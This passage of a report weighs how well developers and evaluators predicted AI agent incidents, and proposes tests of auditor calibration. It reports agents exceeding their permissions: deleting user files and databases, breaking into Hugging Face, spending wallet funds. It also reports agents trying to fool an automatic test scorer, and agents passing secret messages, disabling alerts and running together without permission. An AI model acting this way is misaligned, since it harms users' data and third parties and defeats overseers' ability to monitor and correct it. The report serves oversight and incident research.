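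Three earlier documents contain judgments that are relevant to this behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accompanied the release on July 9. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Sol on June 26. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents working inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

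| Assessor | Judgment beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sol exceeds users' wishes more often than GPT-5.5, but the rate is low | Users reported that Sol had deleted files and whole databases |
| OpenAI | Sol can't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself | Agents, mostly from another model, broke into Hugging Face together |
| METR | OpenAI caught Sol's open misbehavior, which suggests it would catch worse | Agents passed secret messages from May, and OpenAI traced the break-in to them only on July 20 |
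| METR | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones, and this would soon change | Hundreds of agents worked together without permission for days |

The assessors mostly anticipated the kinds of failure that later occurred. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that the model deleted files and that OpenAI had warned of such risks. The system card had also listed disabling a monitoring system as an example of serious misbehavior. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on a later model had switched off automatic alerts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

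It is harder to tell whether OpenAI judged the size of the problem correctly, because it gave few probabilities. Its phrase "absolute rates remain low" is compatible with very different numbers of affected users. If one coding session in 100,000 ended in a serious deletion, a service with 10 million sessions a week would have 100 serious deletions a week. In OpenAI's own test, Sol had avoided overwriting users' data 83% of the time, down from 88% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI described as remaining "strong".

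The claim about attacks may also have been correct as written. It concerned one model working alone, while the agents in July shared their discoveries and used login details that people had carelessly left online. But a committee that took the claim to mean a serious break-in was unlikely would have been wrong within days.

METR's inference about detection did worst. It had argued that because OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use was turning up incidents, it would probably turn up more worrying behavior too. The agents' behavior in July wasn't subtle, but OpenAI's monitors weren't running on those tests, so METR's evidence didn't cover them. An OpenAI team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security alert in July didn't know how serious this was.

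OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this isn't a fair test.

#### Surprise, delay and missing cases

Even specialists who already knew about the break-in misjudged what had happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra lists five things she was "very wrong about" when she began investigating it for METR. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but she and her colleagues found that 1,200 agents had worked out ways to communicate and 700 had worked together on the attack. She had also thought the agents were stealing answers to the test, but most already had a way to get the answers and were trying to fool the automatic scorer.

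Her unusually candid list is good evidence that this incident went beyond what at least one leading specialist had imagined. But like the emergent misalignment survey, it can't show how well calibrated anyone is.

Predictions can also be scored too early, before an incident is known. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. On June 26, for example, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, and OpenAI discovered this in September. A team that had predicted no such incident within 60 days would have looked right on the 60th day. Companies can also delay disclosing incidents they know about. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI did not disclose the wiki case for weeks.

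Counts of incidents also depend on who looks and who publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These cases can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed. OpenAI says that only two of the 19 events AISI identified in one set of tests involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another lab's. A developer with a short public list may have disclosed less.

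Better incident records would help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers should report and what they should keep for investigators, who may need an agent's written reasoning and details of the tools it used. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To check calibration, each record should also include what the evaluators had predicted, the probability they gave it, and how many similar tasks went normally.

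### Does skill on checkable questions carry over?

All three methods test people on questions with known answers, then trust their judgment on a question whose answer is unknown. That inference could easily fail. For example, the forecasters who best predicted the Active Site trial gave about the same estimates of the risk of a catastrophic outbreak as everyone else.

Skill doesn't always carry over, even between similar tasks. In *AuditBench*, tools that helped the auditor with easy models often made it worse at auditing hard ones. In January 2026, Anthropic's auditors caught every overt saboteur planted for them. That March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and pointed to minor real misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Missing minor faults is less serious than missing a saboteur, and an auditor may be better at finding large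 faults, but catching every planted saboteur didn't mean the audit would find everything that mattered to METR.

Cooke's shuffled panels are the best evidence that experts who are well calibrated on some questions tend to be well calibrated on others. But the questions came from the same field and were usually of the same kind.

A developer could test whether auditors' confidence stays accurate as faults get rarer by planting faults in models that appear in one conversation in 100, one in 1,000, or one in 10,000. The auditors investigate these models and state their confidence each time. They then predict how well they will do with faults that appear once in 100,000 conversations, and the developer compares their predictions with the results. If the auditors catch 80% of the most common faults and 20% of the rarest, and their confidence falls to match, they recognize the limits of their skill.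 If they are still 90% sure about the rarest ones, nobody should trust their confidence about even rarer faults.

The evidence would be even stronger if scores on planted faults or known-answer questions predicted who later found real problems. An outside body could score many auditors, have them all assess the same new models, and wait a year to see which real faults came to light. With only ten auditors, the correlation would have to be about .65 to be distinguishable from chance, so the exercise would need more auditors, drawn from several organizations. The real faults would also have to differ from the planted ones, or the result would show only that the auditors could recognize a familiar kind of fault.

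Until someone has such evidence, a team's record on checkable questions is more useful for showing that the team is overconfident than for supporting its claims. Suppose a team says that a release has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a catastrophe, but in realistic tests with planted faults, 5% of the models it cleared had a serious fault. If a model with a missed fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, missed faults alone add a risk of 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the team's figure.

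The team could defend 1 in 1 million under the same assumption only if it missed a serious fault in at most one of every 1,000 models it cleared. To show this by the 3/*n* rule, it would need to clear about 3,000 test models in a row without missing a serious fault.
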